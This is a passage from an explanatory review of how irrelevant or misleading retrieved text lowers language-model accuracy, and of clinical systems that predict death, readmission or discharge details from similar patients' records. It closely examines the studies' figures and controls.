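They conclude that symbolic rules matter more as the number of facts grows. A tendency to answer "relevant" could also explain the results. A model that always gave that answer would make no mistakes on an application with all ten facts, which makes every earlier case relevant, but it would be wrong about nearly every case on an application with six.

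With six facts, about half of the applications would have no relevant precedent among their ten cases (0.94^10 ≈ 0.5). The default is the right answer for all of these, so ignoring the earlier cases would be right more than half the time, yet the separate check was right only 35% of the time. A hospital whose search usually returns irrelevant patients is closer to the top of this table than the bottom.

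The formal rules determine the correct answers here, and many of the earlier outcomes were random, so knowledge of banking couldn't help a model much and may have hurt. When all the cases were in one prompt, the models sometimes just counted favourable and unfavourable facts, even when told not to.

### Irrelevant and distracting text

Research on irrelevant text in prompts began with simpler material, school mathematics problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each problem. In a problem about how many fairground tickets Jeanne needs, the extra sentence might give the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station, or somebody's shoe size.

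The test used Codex, an early OpenAI model, and a prompt with one worked example. Accuracy was 95% on the 100 original problems and 72.4% on the versions with an added sentence. It was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Codex solved every version it was given for only 6% of the problems.

Text that resembles the query is also the most harmful in retrieval. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and one passage that didn't contain the answer. The model should reply that it can't answer, so they measured the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answers anyway.

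They then placed distracting passages beside one that did contain the answer. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The useful passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, but another described a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A small model, Falcon-3-3B, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Across seven models, a strongly distracting passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a strongly distracting passage and to 80.1% with a weakly distracting one. The strongly distracting passages were unusually bad, since Amiraz and colleagues selected those with a distracting effect above 0.8.

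They also found that better search can make retrieval mistakes more harmful. Adding a reranker, a second model that sorts the search results more accurately, made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting on average. An irrelevant passage has to look very much like an answer for a good search system to rank it highly.

Irrelevant or misleading text can also lower the accuracy of stronger reasoning models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 11 benchmarks, adding random documents, random chat histories or misleading text written to resemble each question. On one set of questions that require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored 84% with nothing added, 81% with a random document and 33% with the misleading text. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the misleading text lowered its score only from 87.7%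 to 83.2%.

The headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is misleading because it averages the benchmarks with a harmonic mean, which very low scores dominate. The 80% drop belongs to a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one tool-use benchmark fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, that model's drop is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%. Those losses are still large, but a language model wrote the look-alike text, which may be more misleading than anything an ordinary search would find.

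Evidence on medical questions is more limited. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), altering one retrieved document to conflict with the others lowered a model's accuracy on MedQA from 35.09% to 22.81%. Those percentages match 20 and 13 correct answers out of 57, so the difference may be only seven questions. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o became worse at finding a fact as the number of look-alike sentences grew, based on only ten trials for each number of sentences.

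A poorly matched example can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football" when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. Adding that the primary language in Russia is Russian moved its guesses to "Spanish". The sentence about Russia doesn't contain the answer, but it shows what kind of answer to give, as examples with random labels can.

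### When models fall back on what they know

A model given useless examples could ignore them and answer from what it learned in training. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested whether small models do this, using Wikipedia passages instead of past cases. Pandey first found the questions each model answered correctly without passages, then asked those questions again with passages added.

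When given passages from an ordinary search, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 64% of the answers it had got right without them. The loss was 54% at 3 billion parameters and 51% at 7 billion. Even when the passages contained the answer, the models lost between 42% and 57%. The 7-billion model gained some answers it had not known, but too few to make up for the losses, so ordinary search lowered its overall accuracy by about 3 points. Passages guaranteed to contain the answer raised it by 4 points.

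Some of the losses that Pandey attributes to distraction probably have other causes. He scored answers by exact match, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence counted as wrong. The standard prompt also told the models to answer from the context. A model that declined to reply because it found no answer there would have been faithful to the evidence, but the score counts this as a loss. After any change to the prompt, a model is also likely to miss questions that it first got right by luck, so the test needed a control with harmless extra text.

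Pandey tested whether the instruction to use the passages affected accuracy. On 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.0% when told to use the passages and 12.5% when told it could rely on its own knowledge instead, a difference of one question. Without passages it scored 19.5%. On questions whose passages lacked the answer, it scored 3.8% under either instruction and 10% without passages.

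Larger models seem to ignore poor examples more readily. In the earlier comparison with kNN, poor examples generally changed GPT-4o-mini's answers less than those of two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3 points when given a random document and 51 when given a look-alike, which suggests that how obvious the mismatch is also matters.

When none of the passages in its prompt was relevant, Llama-3.1-8B answered 40% of TriviaQA questions correctly. After Amiraz and colleagues trained it on 800 questions from another dataset, accompanied by highly distracting passages, it answered 69% correctly. So few questions can't have taught it the answers, so the passages had probably been keeping it from using what it already knew.

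For the hospital, it would be a partial success if the model ignored three irrelevant patient examples and fell back on its general knowledge of heart failure, because that knowledge doesn't include how often this ward's own patients return.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a similarity threshold, which can remove obviously irrelevant patients, but those probably do the least harm. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages the search ranked highest were the most distracting, and a threshold would keep those. A hospital could choose a cut-off by counting how many archived patients would be left without examples at each candidate value, and checking whether the model is more accurate for those patients without examples.

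A relevance filter has the model judge each retrieved case before using it. This could reject the nursing home example, which a similarity score would miss, but it requires an extra run of the model for every case. The credit card results show that when few cases are relevant, a filter that too readily judges cases relevant can be worse than no filter. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the first 10% of related but unhelpful passages caused much of the loss in accuracy, so a filter may have to remove nearly all of them to recover much of it.

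Contrasting cases might show the model which fact matters. For example, the prompt could pair Patient B with a similar woman who went to a nursing home and stayed well. The closest evidence comes from a test of Codex, in which accuracy on the altered mathematics problems rose from 72.4% to 76.8% when the one worked example contained an irrelevant sentence and a solution that ignored it. Accuracy on ordinary problems did not clearly fall.

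Choosing contrasting cases by their outcomes is riskier. Balancing the neighbours' labels lowered accuracy in the earlier tests on tabular data. Balancing also fixes the share of readmitted neighbours at half for every patient, which makes the outcome-rate calculation useless.

A prompt can give a model permission to ignore the examples in one sentence, but the results vary widely. Telling Codex to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. On ordinary problems, the instruction had no consistent effect, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points on one dataset and raising it by 1.1 on another. Small models improved less. Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model gained only half a point from such permission, and in Lee and colleagues' tests with look-alike text, prompting raised Qwen3-4B's average score only from 24.6 to 25.0. Permission probably helps only if the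 model can tell which text is irrelevant, and a shoe size in a problem about tickets is much easier to spot than a misleading patient record.

Voting over 20 attempts worked better for Codex, raising accuracy to 88.1%, but it requires 20 times as many runs. Voting would help less if the same misleading patient led most attempts to the same wrong answer.

Training can make a model more resistant to distraction, if the hospital can change the model's weights. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training with strong distractors improved performance even on mathematics problems unlike those in the training set. Training on distracting passages raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 12.8% to 32.0% when no passage was relevant. When a relevant passage was present, the trained model scored 59.8%, about 3 percentage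 points below a version trained on ordinary search results.

A model's performance with distractors also depends on how it is trained. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate good answers to prompts containing distractors, its average score with look-alike text fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding it for picking out the helpful information raised the average to 33.4.

None of these remedies corrects an archive with the wrong outcome rate. The hospital could restore the true proportions, but many prompts would then contain no examples of readmitted patients. It could instead keep the balanced archive, calculate the corrected risk of 31% outside the model and put it in the prompt. The doctor could check that figure by hand, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model would use it.

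## Clinical prediction with records of similar patients

The heart failure ward is an invented example, but researchers have built several systems that predict deaths, readmissions, diagnoses or treatments using similar patients' records. Most of them use MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, large sets of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. The systems usually also put other material in the prompt, such as medical literature, so a high score alone doesn't show that the similar patients' records helped.

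### How a system finds similar patients

Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*, describe a system that suggests treatments. It compares embeddings of patients' notes and coded data, then puts the most similar past patients' records and treatments in the prompt. In the sample prompt, the patient is a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and back pain. Both retrieved records contain a recommendation for acetaminophen, 650 mg every six hours, and the model repeats it word for word. This could be a sensible use of precedent or just the copying effect. The records also don't show whether the drug relieved anyone's pain.

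Embeddings can blur important differences. Sepsis and septic shock are closely related, but septic shock is much more often fatal, as Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out. Their system, TRACER, compares coded records directly. Each patient becomes a set of diagnoses, procedures and medications, and the Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either:

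$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the man with heart failure has four codes: heart failure, high blood pressure, a diuretic and a heart scan. Patient B has heart failure, the diuretic and the scan, plus diabetes and insulin. The two men's records share three of the six codes that appear in either record, so their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Patient C has the same three shared codes plus only kidney disease, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The formula gives every code the same weight, and it ignores the fact that a patient lives alone unless someone has coded it.

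TRACER uses this similarity as one of five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini gives each diagnosis a severity score from 1 to 20, based on medical abstracts and encyclopedia summaries. The scores go into a graph of medical concepts joined by relations such as "can cause".
2. For a new patient, the system looks for short paths through the graph that connect the codes of one visit to those of the next. It keeps some that suggest rising risk and some that suggest recovery.
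3. It selects relevant passages from the patient's own notes.
4. It compares the codes from the patient's two most recent visits with those of other patients, and takes the five with the highest Jaccard similarity.
5. GPT-4o-mini receives all of this, including the five patients' outcomes, writes its reasoning and predicts 1 or 0.

The choice of similarity measure made little difference. When Jeon and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding of the whole visit history instead, macro F1 for predicting deaths on MIMIC-IV fell from 0.883 to 0.880.

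### Why accuracy misleads when deaths are rare

The main test of TRACER used 932 patients from MIMIC-III. The task was to predict which of them would die at their next hospital visit, and 101 (10.8%) did. A program that always predicts survival would therefore be 89.2% accurate without identifying any of the deaths.

Sensitivity, the share of deaths that the system finds, exposes this failure. Specificity is the share of survivors it correctly identifies. Macro F1 is the average of one F1 score for deaths and one for survivors:

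$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of deaths correctly predicted, *FP* the number wrongly predicted and *FN* the number missed. The counts below are calculated from the rates Jeon and colleagues report. GRASP and StageNet are older neural networks.

| System | Deaths found, of 101 | False alarms, of 831 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict survival | 0 | 0 | 89.2% | 0.47 |
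| GRASP | 5 | 3 | 89.4% | 0.52 |
| StageNet | 19 | 67 | 83.9% | 0.56 |
| TRACER without similar patients | 51 | about 32 | about 91% | 0.75 |
| TRACER | 72 | 39 | 92.7% | 0.82 |

GRASP correctly classifies only two more patients than the program that always predicts survival, and it misses 96 deaths. StageNet finds nearly four times as many deaths as GRASP but is less accurate overall than both.

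Sensitivity and specificity can also mislead if the test sample has an unusual outcome rate. For readmission on MIMIC-IV, Jeon and colleagues selected 5,000 patients who returned within 15 days and 5,000 who didn't. About 75% of TRACER's readmission alarms were correct in that test. On a ward where 15% of patients return, only about 35% of its alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

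### Removing the similar patients

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which Jeon and colleagues removed the five similar patients and left the rest of the prompt in place. Without them, TRACER correctly predicted 21 fewer deaths and raised about seven fewer false alarms. Most of the additional patients it flagged when given the similar patients did die, so including them did more than make the model more likely to predict death. In a separate readmission test with 972 patients, removing the similar patients reduced the number of correctly predicted readmissions from 164 to 148, out of 210.

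The measured benefit depended on the rest of the prompt, just as the contribution of a Medprompt component depends on which others are already present. When the researchers removed the paths, notes and demographic details that described the patient, adding the five similar patients raised the number of deaths found only from 22 to 25. A model may need detailed information about the patient to judge whether a similar case applies.

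The experiment has no arm with five random patients, so it can't show that similarity was responsible. TRACER's instructions are to predict survival unless the evidence for death is overwhelming. Any five records that included some deaths might have weakened that instruction, much as a false clinic setting changed diagnoses in the radiology study. Random patients with the same mix of outcomes would be a good control. Jeon and colleagues state that predictions depend mainly on the patient's own data, which should limit shortcuts based on other patients' outcomes. But 29% of the deaths TRACER found depended on the similar patients in the prompt.

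Comparing complete systems reveals much less. TRACER's macro F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.64 for KARE, its closest rival, but KARE also shows the model similar patients. TRACER still scored 0.64 with both the patient profile and the similar patients removed. A hospital therefore can't use the difference between the two systems to decide whether to retrieve similar patients.

*Efficient and Effective Internal Memory Retrieval for LLM-Based Healthcare Prediction* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The study fine-tuned two medical models with 7 billion parameters, and one of its baselines added retrieved patient examples. The table gives the AUROC (another name for the AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5.

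| Task | BioMistral, no retrieval | BioMistral, patient examples | Meditron, no retrieval | Meditron, patient examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III | 0.594 | 0.542 | 0.489 | 0.541 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-III | 0.546 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.539 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.446 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.659 | 0.658 |

The examples raised five of the eight scores and lowered three. Many of the scores are close to 0.5, and the largest gain started from a score below that. The models' input contained only short descriptions of diagnosis and procedure codes, so the weak results fit TRACER's finding that similar patients add little when the prompt has little information about the current patient. The models are also small, which could explain the results equally well.

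The outcome labels may also be wrong. Jeon and colleagues found that a software package behind several earlier systems, including KARE, had put hospital visits in the wrong order and miscalculated the time between them. Correcting these errors on MIMIC-III raised the recorded death rate from 5.4% to 10.8% and cut the readmission rate from 54.8% to 21.6%. Li and colleagues followed KARE's definition of readmission, and their data may contain the same error. Two of their baselines have exactly the scores that would result from predicting readmission for every patient if 51.8% were readmitted, which is close to the uncorrected rate of 54.8%.

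### Fifteen similar patients' discharge reports

Ou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA*, wrote 1,280 questions about which diagnoses to record, which drugs to prescribe or which instructions to give when a patient leaves hospital. Their system, ExpRAG, searches in two stages because the full collection of reports is too large to search closely. It first picks the 15 most similar patients by averaging the Jaccard similarities for diagnoses, medications and procedures. It then uses a text search to extract passages relevant to the question from those patients' discharge reports.

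They compared this with giving the model no other patients, and with choosing the 15 patients by embeddings of their reports. GPT-4o scored highest on most measures:

| Question | No other patients | Chosen by report text | Chosen by coded records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (accuracy) | 90.0% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| Diagnoses (F1) | 0.510 | 0.493 | 0.530 |
| Medications (F1) | 0.486 | 0.601 | 0.638 |

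All five models did better on these three measures with ExpRAG than without other patients' records. The gain in F1 on medication questions ranged from 0.009 for Mistral-7B to 0.152 for GPT-4o. F1 gives credit for a partly correct list of drugs, and GPT-4o got the whole list right on only 9.7% of these questions.

Patients chosen by report text produced about three quarters of GPT-4o's gain on medications, and random patients might have produced some of it too. Many of the wrong options came from the patient's own record, such as drugs used during the stay. Part of the task is therefore to predict which of a patient's drugs and diagnoses doctors at this hospital put in a discharge report, and a model could learn that from almost any set of reports. The number of patients also made little difference. With GPT-3.5, going from 5 patients to 25 changed the F1 score for diagnoses from 0.511 to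 0.515.

The search may use information that a doctor wouldn't have yet. Ou and colleagues hid the later sections of each patient's report from the model, but they matched patients partly on diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually finalise after discharge. When the search ignored those codes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on diagnosis questions fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 18.2%, although F1 fell from 0.504 to 0.446. Answers leaking through the search could therefore explain some of the gain, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

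In *MED-COPILOT*, Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of similar patients' cases separately from the rest of their system. They gave GPT-4.1-mini similar cases from a store of 36,000, half from MIMIC-IV and half synthetic. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.1% on MedQA, a gain of about six questions, and from 86.8% to 91.4% on a set of clinical questions from MMLU. Adding clinical guidelines instead raised both scores more, to 87.0% and 95.2%. The model also wrote treatment plans for 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, and these overlapped slightly more with the doctors' plans when it had similar cases. Half the store comes from the same database, so this last gain could be inflated if any test patients were also in the store.

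### Showing the model an earlier mistake

In *Case Prompting to Mitigate Large Language Model Bias for ICU Mortality Prediction*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) retrieve one past patient whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly. They ran Qwen3-32B on the training patients and collected its errors. GPT-4 then checked whether changing a patient's sex, age or race would have changed the prediction. For each new patient, their method, CAse Prompting, finds the most similar patient among these errors who matches on at least two demographic attributes. The prompt includes that patient's features, true outcome and type of bias.

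The test set had 13,546 intensive care patients, of whom 14.5% died. AUPRC, in the table below, averages precision (the share of flagged patients who died) over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.145. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting a 14.5% risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.124.

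| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain prompt | 0.806 | 0.497 | 0.725 | 0.110 |
| Qwen, told to be fair | 0.791 | 0.479 | 0.705 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, told to be fair and reason in steps | 0.785 | 0.475 | 0.632 | 0.110 |
| Qwen with a past mistake | 0.873 | 0.694 | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost | 0.866 | 0.548 | 0.724 | 0.084 |

With the past mistake in its prompt, Qwen correctly predicted about 245 more of the 1,965 deaths and raised about 380 fewer false alarms. Its accuracy was still only 77.7%, compared with 85.5% for always predicting survival. The instructions about fairness and reasoning can't explain the improvement, because they lowered AUROC when used without a case. The gap in false alarm rates between men and women shrank from 8.3 points to 0.3, but a gap of 12.6 points between younger and older patients remained.

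A past mistake carries more information than an ordinary similar case. If the model had predicted death for a similar patient who survived, including that case in the prompt implies that the model overestimates the risk for such patients. Zhang and colleagues didn't test examples of similar patients whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, or randomly chosen mistakes, so their results can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the correction.

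The comparison with XGBoost needs care. XGBoost's reported sensitivity and specificity (0.849) imply an accuracy of about 83%, but its reported accuracy is 74.1%, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The table of patient characteristics also implausibly records no mechanical ventilation among 45,153 intensive care patients, so both methods may have lacked an important predictor of death. Even on the published figures, XGBoost had the better Brier score, meaning its probabilities were closer to the outcomes overall. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Brown and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did far worse than gradient-boosted trees on records from two sources. XGBoost also performed better in the kidney-injury trial.

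### Reasons that read well

Several of these systems give doctors the model's written reasoning as an explanation, and examples can improve that writing. In a 2026 study of 200 assisted-reproduction cases in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, blinded raters preferred text that a model had produced with curated examples, while GPT-4o, used as a rater, did not detect the difference. Such ratings of text quality don't measure faithfulness.

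Published samples of the reasoning show why a doctor should compare it with the records. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, TRACER predicts that an 84-year-old woman will die. Its reasoning includes the claim that similar patients who were unstable and needed invasive treatment, such as ventilation, overwhelmingly did badly. The accompanying figure lists three similar patients, two of whom died. However, the summary for one of those two mentions no treatment except diuretics. The figure shortens the records, so the full prompt may support the claim better.

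In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model lowers its estimate of a 65-year-old White man's risk of death from 0.55 to 0.45 and refers to a tendency to overestimate the risk for non-White patients. That reason doesn't apply to him, whatever caused the change.

### Hiding findings to see what a diagnosis depends on

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, test models' behaviour without relying on their stated reasons. They split a case into six or eight findings, then ask for a diagnosis with every possible combination of those findings visible. For each combination *T*, they record the margin *v<sub>d</sub>*(*T*), which is the log-probability of diagnosis *d* minus that of its strongest competitor. The interaction of a set of findings *S* is the part of the margin that its smaller subsets don't explain:

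$$I_d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_d(T)$$

For two findings, this is the margin with both, minus the margin with each alone, plus the margin with neither.

They applied this to five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, using 900 cases from three datasets. Five blinded reviewers with medical training then judged 130 strong interactions from one dataset, rating 111 clinically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid or like shortcuts. In some of the invalid ones, the absence of recent travel made a model favour an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The sample deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate.

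Liao and colleagues found all 11 by searching combinations of up to three findings. Hiding one finding at a time would have found none of them, and hiding pairs would have found four. The number missed by the search of up to three is unknown. The margin can also show an effect when the top diagnosis stays the same. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, lowered Qwen's margin for that disease by 9.5 without changing its diagnosis. BioMistral's margin fell by only 6.1, but its diagnosis changed.

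The same method could test a system that uses similar patients, by treating each retrieved patient as another item to show or hide. Suppose the margin for readmission of the man with heart failure is 0.2 when the prompt includes neither the fact that he lives alone nor Patient B's record, 0.5 with only the fact that he lives alone, 0.6 with only Patient B's record, and 1.7 with both. The interaction is 1.7 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Patient B's record raises the predicted risk more when the prompt shows that the man shares her circumstances, as it should if the model is drawing an analogy. An interaction near zero would suggest that her record raises the predicted risk of any patient shown beside it.

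Eight findings and five retrieved patients make 8,192 combinations, but only 378 of them contain three items or fewer. A hospital could run the model on those 378 for a sample of patients. It would also have to reverse the outcome in Patient B's record, because hiding the whole record can't show which part mattered.

### Checks that these systems still need

The studies that predict death or readmission all use MIMIC. TRACER did well on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, but these datasets come from the same hospital, so the second result isn't external validation. Another hospital may code diagnoses differently, which would change the Jaccard similarities as well as the predictions.

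Each system needs to be checked for leakage. TRACER is supposed to predict a patient's next visit from earlier ones, all of which the patient must have survived. But the reasoning about the 84-year-old woman describes a steady decline with no signs of recovery, which sounds more like a final stay. If the prompt included notes from the visit to be predicted, the model's task was much easier than a doctor's would be.

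Jeon and colleagues compared TRACER with more than a dozen other systems, but not with boosted trees or a simple vote among the five retrieved patients. The vote would need almost no extra computation, because the system already has those patients' outcomes. None of these studies made predictions for patients still in hospital and then checked the outcomes. Such a trial would show whether the codes and notes are available in time, and whether the alarms lead doctors to do anything that helps.
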